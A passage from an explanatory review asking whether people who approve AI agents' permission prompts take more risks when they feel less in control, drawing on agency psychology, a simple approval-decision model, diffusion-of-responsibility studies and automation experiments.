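# Does a reduced sense of agency make people who approve AI agent actions take more risks?

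## The approver's task and the meaning of sense of agency

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. Before some of these actions, many agents stop and show a permission prompt to an approver, the person who must allow or refuse the action before it goes ahead. People who let an automated system act for them tend to feel less in control of what follows, which raises the worry that approvers who feel this way will take more risks. Assessing that worry requires knowing what approvers do, what "feeling in control" means and how to measure it.

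### What the approver does and does not do

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up a project. The agent stops to request approval for a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) meant to delete a file named "~". The developer clicks "approve". But an unquoted tilde in a shell command stands for the user's home directory, so the command deletes the developer's own files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of file misuse for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and in one of them an agent made this mistake.

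To say yes or no to one action, an approver has to judge both what the operation will do and whether it fits the task they handed over. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they did not expect.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that products vary greatly in what they show the approver. Some show little more than a request to allow the action, some add an explanation of the risk, and some show every changed line of a file. Even with a full display, it can be hard to tell what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user had asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained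 a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result, along with an option not to ask again about that kind of command. A short command such as "python3 setup.py" can be even harder to judge, because it looks routine but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The approver did not choose deletion as the remedy, write the command or run it. Researchers describe this division of work by its level of automation, meaning how much of the detecting, deciding, preparing and executing the machine does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a scale for AI agents with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver is one step from only watching but can still veto an action. Some people take back more of the work when the stakes rise. Salerno and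 colleagues' interviewee who once saw an agent ask to delete the whole C drive now asks why a deletion is necessary, and prefers to do it by hand if the reason holds up.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts probably concern safe commands.

### Control over what, and in what sense

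The sense of agency, or felt control, is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, classifies the sense of agency by what a person feels control over, which can be a decision (I chose this), a movement (I moved my hand) or an outcome (I made the light come on). *From Freedom From to Freedom To* gives an example in which a person is sure of the movement but not the outcome. A man in a firing squad knows that he pulled the trigger, but cannot know whether his bullet killed the prisoner, because one rifle conventionally holds a blank. Experimental evidence also supports distinguishing movement from outcome. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, people's insight into their control over a movement did not correlate with their insight into their control over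 its outcome.

The approver fully controls the click. The decision is only partly theirs, since they chose to allow the deletion but the agent proposed it. They have less control over the outcome, which comes at the end of a process that someone else's software set up and will carry out. An approver could therefore honestly report either strong or weak control, depending on the question. The outcome matters most for risk because it determines the damage.

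Felt control also has two parts, the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. The feeling is the immediate background sense of having done something, which people mostly notice when it fails, as when a light switch does nothing. The judgement is the answer a person gives when asked how far they caused or controlled an outcome. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found that the two can differ when people instruct a computer that then acts for them. Indirect measurement showed no feeling of agency over the final outcome, but when asked directly, participants judged that they had caused it, provided the outcome was meaningful and their instruction was specific. It is unclear how this finding applies to clicking "approve", because the approver accepts a specific command that they did not specify themselves.

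### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking participants, after the event, to mark a scale or answer a yes-or-no question about control or causation. This is easy and direct, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out that people may answer as they think the experimenter expects, and that the question may itself change the experience. An approver who has just allowed a disaster also has a motive to say that they had no control over it.

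For the feeling, the usual tool is intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. In the classic experiment a person watches a hand sweep round a clock face, presses a key at a moment of their choosing, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. They report where the hand stood when they pressed or, in other blocks of trials, when they heard the tone. Comparison blocks contain only the key press or only the tone. People place the press a little later when it causes a tone, and the tone a little earlier when their press caused it. Binding is the sum of the two shifts:

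binding = (press with tone − press alone) + (tone alone − tone after press)

If the perceived time of the press moves 15 milliseconds later and that of the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the perceived interval shrinks by 60 milliseconds. A quicker method is to have participants estimate the whole interval. Didion and colleagues used this method because it suits more complex tasks, although it cannot show which end of the interval moved.

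Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. Early studies suggested that it does, because binding occurred with voluntary movements and vanished or reversed with involuntary ones. But binding may instead reflect perceived causation. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* summarises experiments in which binding occurred whenever people saw one event as the cause of another, even when agency and intention were held constant. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* goes further and calls the agency interpretation theoretically unnecessary, since later studies found comparable binding without any intended action.

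*The developmental profile of temporal binding* suggests that causation produces binding and that acting for oneself strengthens it. In its second experiment, participants judged intervals shorter when the experimenter's action began them than when the events were unrelated, and shorter still when their own action began them (the odds of a higher time estimate were 1.26 times as great when the experimenter acted as when the participant did).

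A second difficulty is that binding and ratings often do not correlate. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no correlation in patients or healthy controls, and *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* found one only in people with few symptoms. Sometimes binding does not appear at all. In the virtual-reality experiment in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, time compression at the longer delays was greater for passive movements than for active ones, the reverse of the textbook result.

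Automation that adds steps between a click and its effect could weaken the perceived causal link, and therefore binding, whether or not the person's experience of control changes. Reduced binding alone is therefore weak evidence that a person feels less in control. The evidence would be considerably stronger if the same people also gave lower ratings of control.

### Where felt control comes from

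The oldest explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model, which came out of research on how the brain controls movement. When a person has a goal, such as having the light on, the brain computes a command to the muscles. A copy of that command goes to an internal model, which predicts the movement's result. The brain then compares the prediction with sensory feedback about what happened. The sense of agency is strong when the two match and weaker when they don't.

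Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, put this to an awkward test. In two experiments with 16 people each, participants flicked a pen across a tablet towards a target on a screen, with the arm hidden and the cursor invisible. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but on some trials the program showed green after a near miss or red after a true hit. If the comparator model is right, a false hit should feel uncontrolled, because the movement predicted a miss. It did not. Ratings followed the colour, and in the first experiment the data favoured a simpler account, in which people compare the result with their goal, by a Bayes factor of about 10 to the power of 116. (The rating question asked how responsible participants felt, on a slider from "no control" to "full control", so it ran two notions together.)

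The two accounts have very different implications for approvers. If felt control depends on predictions from muscle commands, approvers should feel hardly any control over the outcome, because the command to click a button can be used to predict the click but very little about which files will be deleted. If it depends on getting what one wanted, an approver whose agent nearly always does the job might feel quite in control without having contributed much.

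A third account treats the sense of agency as an estimate that the brain pieces together from several cues. Some are internal, like signals from the muscles, and some external, like what the person sees or what someone has told them. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow the mathematics from research on perception, where each cue counts in proportion to its reliability. If cue *j* has variance σ²ⱼ (how much it jumps about from one occasion to the next), its weight is

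wⱼ = (1/σ²ⱼ) / Σᵢ (1/σ²ᵢ)

If two cues have variances of 1 and 4, the less variable one gets a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Bayes' rule adds prior expectations as another source with its own reliability. The account fits a finding that is hard to explain with the comparator model. Showing people the effect of a movement beforehand can make them feel they caused it, and the influence is stronger when the movement was involuntary. The internal signal is weak in that case, so the external cue gets more weight. Moore and Fletcher concede that the evidence for the account is indirect.

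An approver has excellent internal cues about the finger movement that approves the command, but for the deletion itself they have to rely on the text of the prompt, on knowing who proposed the command, and on whether the result looks right. If the cue account is correct, the wording of a prompt could raise or lower the approver's felt control without changing their actual power.

### Neighbours of felt control

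Actual control is how far a person's choices change what happens. In the false hits, people felt control they didn't have. Conversely, an approver who has clicked through two hundred prompts may feel like a bystander, even though they could have blocked any of the actions.

Felt responsibility is how far a person thinks they are answerable for an outcome. It often accompanies felt control, and *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) treats a reliable sense of agency as essential to attributing responsibility. But the developer who approved the tilde command might sincerely say that the loss was beyond their control and still feel obliged to apologise to a client whose work was lost.

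Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas felt control is about oneself. A common definition bases trust on how well the system seems to perform, how it works and what it is for. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students carry out everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. Students rated output as successful but still regretted that the agent had acted without showing them first, so they could be confident in the quality of the work without feeling in control of whether it went ahead. After the task in which the agent sent an email to a professor, their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65 out of 5. Their trust was also lowest on that task, at 3.10, so trust and felt control were not completely separate.

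### Two ways to approve a dangerous action

Risk-taking means knowingly choosing an option with a higher chance of loss for the sake of a gain. An approver can make the same click and accept an unnoticed risk, which is a danger they did not look for or did not recognise.

Let *g* be what the approver gains by saying yes (mostly time), *L* the loss if things go wrong, and *p* the chance of that loss as the approver sees it. A person who weighs the gain against the expected loss will approve when *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. A risk-taker knows that *p* is substantial and approves anyway, because they want the gain or do not fear the loss. The developer with the tilde wrongly thought *p* was close to zero, so they did not knowingly accept a substantial risk.

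Zhong and colleagues found traces of both in their 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent run without asking for approval, accepting the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information for an informed choice. The counts overlap and come from public complaints, so they don't measure how common either is. The first group is also not a pure case of risk-taking, because users who switch off the prompts accept danger in general without seeing the particular command that will do the harm.

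Telling people about the danger shows whether they had failed to notice a risk or were knowingly taking it. If approvals drop once the prompt states plainly that the command will erase the home directory, people had not noticed the risk, but if they still approve, they are choosing to take it. In a standard laboratory measure, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (balloon task), each pump of a simulated balloon earns money until the person stops or the balloon bursts and the money is lost. Because participants know the balloon can burst, the task measures their appetite for risk and cannot detect whether someone has stopped paying attention to a screen full of commands.

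### The claim as a chain

The worry about approvers is really three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Delegating to a machine lowers felt control.
2. Lower felt control raises risk-taking.
3. The effect carries over to people who approve an AI agent's actions.

If the first link holds, people randomly assigned to a higher level of automation should report less control over the outcome than people who do the same task by hand. The results have to be equally good in both groups, because otherwise success or failure could explain the difference.

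The second link needs an experiment that changes felt control without changing the odds or payoffs, and finds that people then knowingly choose the riskier option. Studies that join the first two links usually test for mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. If *a* is the effect of automation on felt control, and *b* is the effect of felt control on risk-taking with automation held fixed, the indirect effect is *a* × *b*. The claim that automation increases risk-taking by lowering felt control requires *a* and *b* both to be negative, which makes their product positive. If *b* is positive, losing felt control makes people more careful, and the claim fails at this link. Even a result with the right signs can mislead, because the experimenter assigns the automation but only measures felt control. Tiredness, for example, could both lower felt control and change risk-taking.

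The third link is the hardest to test, partly because a laboratory machine that errs on a fixed schedule is a poor stand-in for a coding agent, whose serious errors are rare and follow no pattern that an approver could easily memorise. The right experiment would give approvers real permission prompts from such an agent, measure how much control they feel, and ask them what each command would do before they approve or reject it. The claim would hold only if those who felt less in control approved more of the dangerous commands that they had correctly described as dangerous. If they approved more only because they had stopped reading, the damage might be just as bad, but a greater appetite for risk would not be the cause.

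## Why less felt control could raise or lower risk-taking

Theories differ on how losing a sense of control affects people's willingness to take risks. If feeling in control makes danger seem smaller or rewards more attractive, people who lose that feeling should become more careful. If losing it makes people feel less responsible for a loss, they may give the loss less weight and take more risks. Their willingness to take risks may also stay the same, but they may feel uninvolved, stop checking, and approve dangerous actions they would otherwise have refused.

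### A model of the approver's choice

A small model shows where these theories differ. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent has proposed a command, and the approver can either approve it unread or stop to check it. As before, *p* is the chance of harm as the approver sees it and *L* is the loss. *G* is the gain from approving unread, and *w* is the weight the approver gives to the loss. Someone who counts the loss in full has a *w* of 1, and someone who feels that half of it is another person's problem has a *w* of 0.5. If stopping to check counts as zero, approving unread is worth

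(1 − p) × G − p × w × L

This is above zero, so that the approver goes ahead without checking, when

p < G / (G + wL)

Under the simpler rule of approving when *g* is greater than *p* × *L*, the approver keeps the gain even when harm follows. When harm is rare, the two rules give almost the same answer.

Suppose that approving a command unread saves one minute, and the damage from a harmful command takes 199 minutes to repair. If the approver gives the loss its full weight (*w* = 1), the threshold is 1/200, so they skip the check whenever they think the chance of harm is below 0.5%. If they give it half that weight (*w* = 0.5), the threshold roughly doubles to 1/100.5, or about 1%.

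The formula covers only the decision whether to check. People who think a check is worthwhile may still not make it, or may look at the command and see nothing wrong. If these people check with probability *c*, and a check exposes a dangerous command with probability *d*, they miss a dangerous command with probability 1 − *c* × *d*.

### Control that makes danger look smaller

The illusion of control is an expectation of personal success that is higher than the odds justify. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, predicted that people would have this illusion when a game of chance had features that normally go with skill, namely competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. In the best-known experiment, described in Clark and Wohl's *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (2021), office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each a card with a football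 player on it. Some picked their card and others were given one. Before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

In another of Langer's experiments, people could swap their lottery ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Some had learned their ticket's three numbers on successive days, which kept them involved, and 64% of them kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned all three numbers at once.

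If felt control lowers *p* in this way, losing it should raise *p* and make people more careful. Suppose a developer thinks a command they wrote has a 0.4% chance of doing harm, but would put the chance at 0.8% if an agent had written it. With the threshold at 0.5%, they would check the command before running it only if the agent had written it.

Driving is closer to the approver's situation than a lottery is. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers video simulations of traffic and asked half to imagine driving and half to imagine being passengers. Those who imagined driving chose faster speeds. The groups did not differ significantly in how closely they would follow another car, which gaps in traffic they would accept, or when they would overtake. Horswill and McKenna suggest that an illusion of control could explain the result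 for speed. But preferred speed does not measure perceived danger, and those who imagined driving may just have enjoyed speed more.

The weakest premise is that felt control changes people's estimates of the odds at all. Langer's participants may have wanted more money for a ticket because they liked the player on it, or because they expected to regret selling a winning ticket. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated how likely they felt they were to win. Choosers averaged 5.49 on a nine-point scale and the others 5.45. In another experiment, both groups bet an average of 21 cents of a 50-cent bonus on their number.

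Choosers did rate their chances higher in some later experiments, where a prize was hidden in one of several boxes. But when Klusowski and colleagues also asked for ratings before the choice, they found that these people already thought one box was more likely to hold the prize, and choosing let them act on that belief. *Click'n'Roll*, an economics experiment in which participants had a financial reason to choose carefully, found no illusion of control either.

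Clark and Wohl wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues were attacking a straw man, since real lottery players pick birthdays and other numbers that already seem special to them. For approvers, a bigger limitation is that lotteries offer no real control, while an approver can veto an action. It can be reasonable for people to think a danger is smaller when they can do something about it.

Real differences in skill can also reverse the prediction. A novice may believe the agent understands shell commands far better than they do. They would then put *p* lower for the agent's command than for their own, so handing over control would make them less careful.

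### Control that makes rewards more attractive

Ashby, Zetzer and colleagues (2024), in *Just Do It*, propose that felt control acts through dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and in learning from rewards. They call their theory "Agency Disinhibits the Dopamine System" (ADDS). The ventral pallidum, a brain region, normally silences about half of the dopamine cells in one part of the midbrain. According to the theory, a rise in felt control leads the hippocampus to excite another region, the nucleus accumbens, which inhibits the ventral pallidum and so lets some of the silent cells become active. With more cells active, an unexpected reward produces a larger burst of dopamine. A fall in felt control has the opposite effect.

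Ashby, in *Sense of Agency and Decision Making*, uses the theory to make a prediction about risk. Greater felt control should raise the value of gains but have much less effect on losses, because decisions about losses seem to depend mostly on other brain systems. Take a coin toss that wins $79 or loses $48. Suppose that a person normally gets a utility (subjective value) of +50 from the win and −50 from the loss, so that they don't care whether they play. If their felt control rises, the win might be worth +69 and the loss −53. The expected utility of the toss is then

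0.5 × 69 + 0.5 × (−53) = 8

and they now want to play. Someone who loses felt control should move the other way and refuse gambles that they used to accept. Ashby suggests that this would be a sensible adaptation, since it is foolish to take big risks when one has little idea what one's actions will do.

Some evidence supports the difference between gains and losses. Ashby describes an experiment by Leotti and Delgado in which people chose between pairs of visual cues or had a computer choose for them. When the cues promised gains, people liked the ones they had chosen more than the ones the computer had chosen. When the cues threatened losses, it made no difference who had chosen. Many studies find that drugs that boost dopamine increase risk-taking, and compulsive gambling is a known side effect of such drugs in people with Parkinson's disease. Results vary, though, and one drug that acts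 on a single type of dopamine receptor reduced risk-taking.

The evidence linking felt control to dopamine is much weaker. Ashby and colleagues inferred the link mainly from studies of rewards that did or did not depend on an animal's or person's actions, because hardly any neuroscience experiments had manipulated felt control itself. They also knew of no study that had tested whether an outcome produces a larger dopamine response when a person has actively chosen it.

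In the approval model, valuing gains less means a smaller *G*. If saving a minute feels worth 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, and the approver checks more often. But this reasoning doesn't fit approval well, because the approver's gain is mostly avoided effort, and ADDS also predicts that people who feel less in control are less motivated to make an effort.

Ashby and colleagues support that prediction with experiments on hungry rats in a maze, where the rats could climb a barrier to reach a large reward or take a small one without climbing. Untreated rats often climbed the barrier, but rats with depleted dopamine usually settled for the small reward. For an approver, the comparable effort is reading the command. Less dopamine could make it more tempting to skip the reading, which would raise *G* and cancel some or all of the added caution.

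ADDS also predicts that lower felt control weakens selective attention, so the checks an approver does make might be worse. Under this theory, an approver who feels less in control could be less willing to take risks but also worse at noticing when they are taking one.

It is unclear whether approvers have little agency in the sense that ADDS requires. The theory assumes that people have more agency when they can predict the results of their behaviour more accurately, and an approver whose agent nearly always does the job can predict those results very well.

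### Feeling less answerable for the loss

Under the theory of diffusion of responsibility, people who make a decision together each feel less responsible for its outcome. This theory best supports the worry that approvers will take more risks.

Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, tested this with 336 students, who met in groups of three and chose how hard an exam question to attempt for money. A question that 10% of a comparison sample had failed paid 17 cents, and one that 90% had failed paid $1.50. The prizes made the average winnings about equal at every level, so choosing a harder question meant taking more risk without a better expected return. Each student chose alone for the first five questions. The next five came under different conditions, and the men's choices changed as follows:

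| Who chose the difficulty | Whose pay depended on the answer | Average change in difficulty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each man alone | His own | +2.4 |
| The group | Each man's own | +5.6 |
| Each man alone | All three men's | −1.6 |
| The group | All three men's (a spinner picked who answered) | +9.4 |
| The group | All three men's (the group picked who answered) | +12.5 |

Women mostly did not show these shifts, although they did take more risk when the group picked who would answer.

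Wallach and colleagues argue that a man who failed after a group decision could console himself that the others shared the blame. In the approval model, that means a lower *w*. With *w* at 1, the threshold is 0.5%, so a developer who puts the chance of harm at 0.8% checks the command. With *w* at 0.5, the threshold is about 1%, so the same developer approves the command unread, even though their estimate of the danger has not changed.

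However, the men took more risk after they had discussed a decision and agreed on it, whereas an approver usually clicks alone. An approver whose client or employer would also bear the loss is most like the men who each chose alone for all three, and those men became more cautious. The theory predicts that approvers will take more risks only if they treat the agent as a partner who shares the decision. Wallach and colleagues also inferred the diffusion of responsibility from the pattern of choices, and a later thesis by Runyan called the research on the hypothesis equivocal.

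The step from less control to less responsibility is the most doubtful one for approvers. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that people overseeing a system felt less responsible when they had only one action to select. But Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted more responsibility for a mistake when they imagined sharing it with an AI than with a human colleague (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*). The researchers attribute this to a belief that an AI has little autonomy, which leaves the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. If approvers reason the same way, working with an agent could raise *w*.

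How accountable people feel may also affect how closely they check an agent's work. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers for *You Shall Not Pass!* and found that those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to accept AI acting on it. The researchers had expected this because people who anticipate having to answer for their work are more vigilant and want to oversee it before they sign off. A developer who feels less accountable might therefore skip a check because a possible loss matters less to them, or check less attentively.

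### Ceasing to look

Engineers have long worried that automation takes people "out of the loop", so that they perform badly when the system fails and they have to step in. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* gives the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases where operators may have been unable to work out what was wrong and retake control. It also cites a proposal that losing the sense of agency over the equipment is one cause of this poor performance.

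Less felt control could raise risk-taking by making people pay less attention to outcomes that do not feel like theirs. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) found that when someone else could also have acted, people felt less control over bad outcomes and showed a weaker brain response linked to monitoring outcomes, even though it was always obvious who had caused each one. An approver with the same tendency might learn less from each mishap. But the brain response came after the outcome, and an approver needs to notice the danger before approving the action.

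In the approval model, this explanation changes *c* and *d* but not *p*, *G* or *w*. Suppose an approver normally makes 90% of the checks they think worthwhile, and each check exposes a dangerous command 80% of the time. Then 28% of dangerous commands get past them. If feeling uninvolved reduces those figures to 50% and 60%, 70% of dangerous commands get past them. That is two and a half times as many, although the approver would still refuse any of these commands if they understood what it did.

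What remains uncertain is whether felt control is the cause. Hundreds of harmless prompts could bore a person who feels fully in charge. Trust could also be responsible. In research on self-driving cars that MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their situation, while their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. (Intending to take the wheel is of course different from noticing that one needs to.)

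Trust also makes it harder to say what counts as inattention. A developer who stops reading after 500 harmless commands may have concluded that *p* is now below the threshold and decided, perhaps reasonably, to accept a small risk. But a developer who means to read every command and finds that they have clicked through the last ten has had a lapse of attention.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

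An experiment that only counts approvals can miss effects of felt control that offset each other. Suppose that losing felt control raises an approver's estimate of the danger from 0.4% to 0.8%, but also halves the weight they give to the loss, so they now approve commands unread below a threshold of about 1% instead of 0.5%. They approve the command unread in both cases, and the approval count doesn't change.

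Two further measurements would help. Experimenters could ask people how likely the agent's commands are to do harm, and could also have them make some choices with the odds and losses stated so plainly that nobody could miss them. If experimenters lowered felt control and kept everything else the same, the explanations would predict different results:

| What losing felt control does | Believed chance of harm | Choices when the odds are plain |
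|---|---|---|
| Makes danger look larger | Rises | No change |
| Makes gains less attractive | No change | More cautious |
| Makes people feel less answerable | No change | Bolder |
| Makes people stop looking | No change | No change |

If people did take more risks, experimenters could test whether responsibility was the reason by changing who must answer for a loss while keeping felt control constant. To test ADDS, they could compare choices between possible gains with choices between possible losses, since the theory predicts a much larger effect on gains.

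The danger of the commands people approve also helps distinguish inattention from a greater willingness to take risks. Halving *w* only changes decisions about commands that the approver thinks have between a 0.5% and a 1% chance of doing harm. With the same gain and loss, a person who knowingly approved a command with an even chance of harm would have to give the loss less than 1/199 of its full weight. But someone who hasn't read a command can approve it even if it is certain to erase their home directory. If people approve blatantly destructive commands as readily as mildly risky ones, it is therefore much more likely that they failed to notice the danger than that they became moderately more willing to take risks.

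## Experiments on how automation and its reliability change felt control

All of these explanations depend on people feeling less in control when they hand work to a machine. Experiments mostly show that they do when the machine makes the decision and the person only presses a button. But when a machine helps people do something better while they still do it themselves, they can feel more in control than they would without help.

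### Four levels of autopilot

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues had 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervise a simulated one. The aircraft followed a planned route until another appeared in its way, circled in red. Avoiding it required choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. Then, after 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

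The computer always detected the conflict. The other steps passed from the person to the computer one at a time:

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

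Participants completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each trial they estimated the time between when the command was engaged and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each set of nine they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

With each increase in automation, people perceived the interval as longer, which means weaker binding, and rated themselves as less of a cause. The effects were large. The level of automation accounted for 69% of the variation in time estimates and 79% of the variation in ratings, excluding variation due to the other factors.

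The third level is the closest match to approving an AI agent's action, because the computer works out what to do and prepares it, but nothing happens until the person presses the button. At the first three levels, people pressed the same button and waited for the same message, and only who had done the work beforehand changed. Differences in the movement or the wait therefore cannot explain why binding and ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency comes partly from choosing and planning an action, not only from comparing the result with a prediction afterwards.

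The press still counted for something, because ratings fell again when the computer pressed the button too. On this evidence, a developer who clicks "approve" should feel less in control than one who types the command, but more in control than one who watches the agent run it. (The last step is less certain for binding than for ratings. Under full automation there was no press to time, so people judged the interval from the green light and sound instead.)

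Berberian and colleagues also correlated the two measures for each participant across the four levels of automation. The average correlation was −0.84, so the interval tended to seem longer at levels where people felt they had caused less. Most studies of binding find weaker agreement. But each correlation uses only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four levels.

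The ratings could differ without any change in how the press felt, because a person who only pressed a button really did contribute less to the manoeuvre than one who planned it, and could be reporting this accurately. Everyone also went through all four levels. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to give each a different rating, even when their sense of agency is the same in all of them. The time estimates are less open to this objection, since people have no obvious reason to stretch them deliberately. Oddly, though, automation had no significant effect on them when the message came after 750 milliseconds.

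The experiment also left out a large part of an approver's job, which is deciding whether to refuse. The computer's headings were meant to avoid the other aircraft, so participants had no reason not to press. Having a real veto might make a person feel more in control than these participants did, especially just after using it.

### Taking away what, whether or when

*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) bases its levels of automation on a model by Brass and Haggard, which divides an intentional action into what to do, whether to do it and when. In the aircraft task, the computer first took over the "what". A person who approves an AI agent's actions still decides whether to act, but the agent writes the command, and its program mostly determines the timing by setting when it stops for permission.

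In *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) varied who prompted the same simple action. They recruited 180 people through a university's student mailing list and divided them into three groups. The first group pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds later. The second group pressed the key when the computer alerted them. For the third group, the computer triggered the tone itself. Participants then reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice.

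On average, people who chose when to press reproduced the interval 29 milliseconds too short, those who pressed after an alert made it 31 milliseconds too long, and those who watched the computer do it made it 84 milliseconds too long. So an alert alone weakened binding, even though people still pressed for themselves and knew what the press would do. The differences are small compared with the standard deviations of the estimates, which were around 400 milliseconds. Zanatto and colleagues did not ask anyone how much control they felt.

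Participants also held either two or eight letters in memory during each trial. The number of letters affected only the group that pressed after an alert, whose average error was 2 milliseconds with two letters and 61 with eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the memory task and the key press competed for the same mental resources. They had also expected an effect in the group that chose when to press, and they attributed its absence to the long delays. *Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) used delays of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds and found that binding was strongest with less automation and a lighter mental load.

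The result is relevant to approvers because many of them do something else while the agent works. If it carries over, a developer who gets a permission prompt while concentrating on another file would feel less control over the outcome than one who was waiting for the prompt. Responding to the prompt also takes more effort than responding to the alert did, since the developer has to read a command and judge it.

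### Instructing a computer

People who use an agent also tell it what to do, often long before the first permission prompt appears. Didion and colleagues ran two online experiments on giving these instructions.

In the first experiment, which had 35 people in the analysis, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. On each trial, participants estimated one of the three intervals between these events. Binding appeared only between the key press and the beep. Participants judged the interval between the beep and the voice about correctly and overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement.

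The researchers point out two weaknesses in this design. The beep came between the instruction and the computer's reply, which is not how people usually interact with computers, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. For the second experiment, which had 47 people in the analysis, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game. A ghost replaced the square, and participants won or lost ten points depending on whether it went left or right. In some rounds participants pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated their choice aloud. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

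This time, binding did appear for the computer's reply. After a correction for the tendency to misjudge longer intervals, people judged the time between their key press and the voice as 42 milliseconds too short. They judged the time between the voice and the ghost's movement as 31 milliseconds too long, but this error was not reliably different from zero. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference to either estimate.

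Letting the computer choose the direction greatly reduced how far participants said they had caused the ghost to move. They rated this every 18 trials, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). After choosing a direction themselves, they mostly judged that they were the cause. After pressing the space bar to let the computer choose, they mostly judged that they were not, whether the computer's pick had won or lost points.

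The binding result is weaker evidence about delegation than it looks. The last interval began with the computer's voice, and participants never estimated the time from their own key press to the ghost's movement, so the result shows only that people did not bind the computer's action to its effect. The experiment also had no rounds in which people moved the ghost directly, so it cannot show that acting through a computer lowered their felt control. Didion and colleagues cite an experiment by Caspar and colleagues for that comparison. It used human agents, and people had more sense of agency over an outcome when they acted themselves than when they ordered someone else to act.

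People may feel less agency when working with a computer than with a human helper. Le et al. (2026) describe an experiment by Sahaï and colleagues in which people felt some agency over a human partner's actions in a joint task, but not over a computer partner's.

Approving also differs from instructing, because the machine has already chosen the command. The space-bar rounds are in some ways the better comparison, because participants set off an action that the computer had chosen. They said that they had caused very little. But they could not know which way the ghost would go, so these rounds resemble approving a command without reading it. An approver who reads and understands a command knows what is coming and could stop it, and so might judge their own part to be much larger.

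Most users of agents are in both positions within an hour. A developer might ask an agent to fix a bug, then approve thirty commands it proposes. They may feel that the fix is theirs because they asked for it, but that none of the commands are.

### Help that raises felt control

In the experiments described so far, people acted once and waited for a result. Automation has had quite different effects when people steer something continuously and the machine helps them steer better.

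In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked 17 students to use the left and right arrow keys to guide a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded to each key press after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half of the trials, the computer secretly helped by ignoring any key press that would have turned the dot away when it was heading roughly towards the square.

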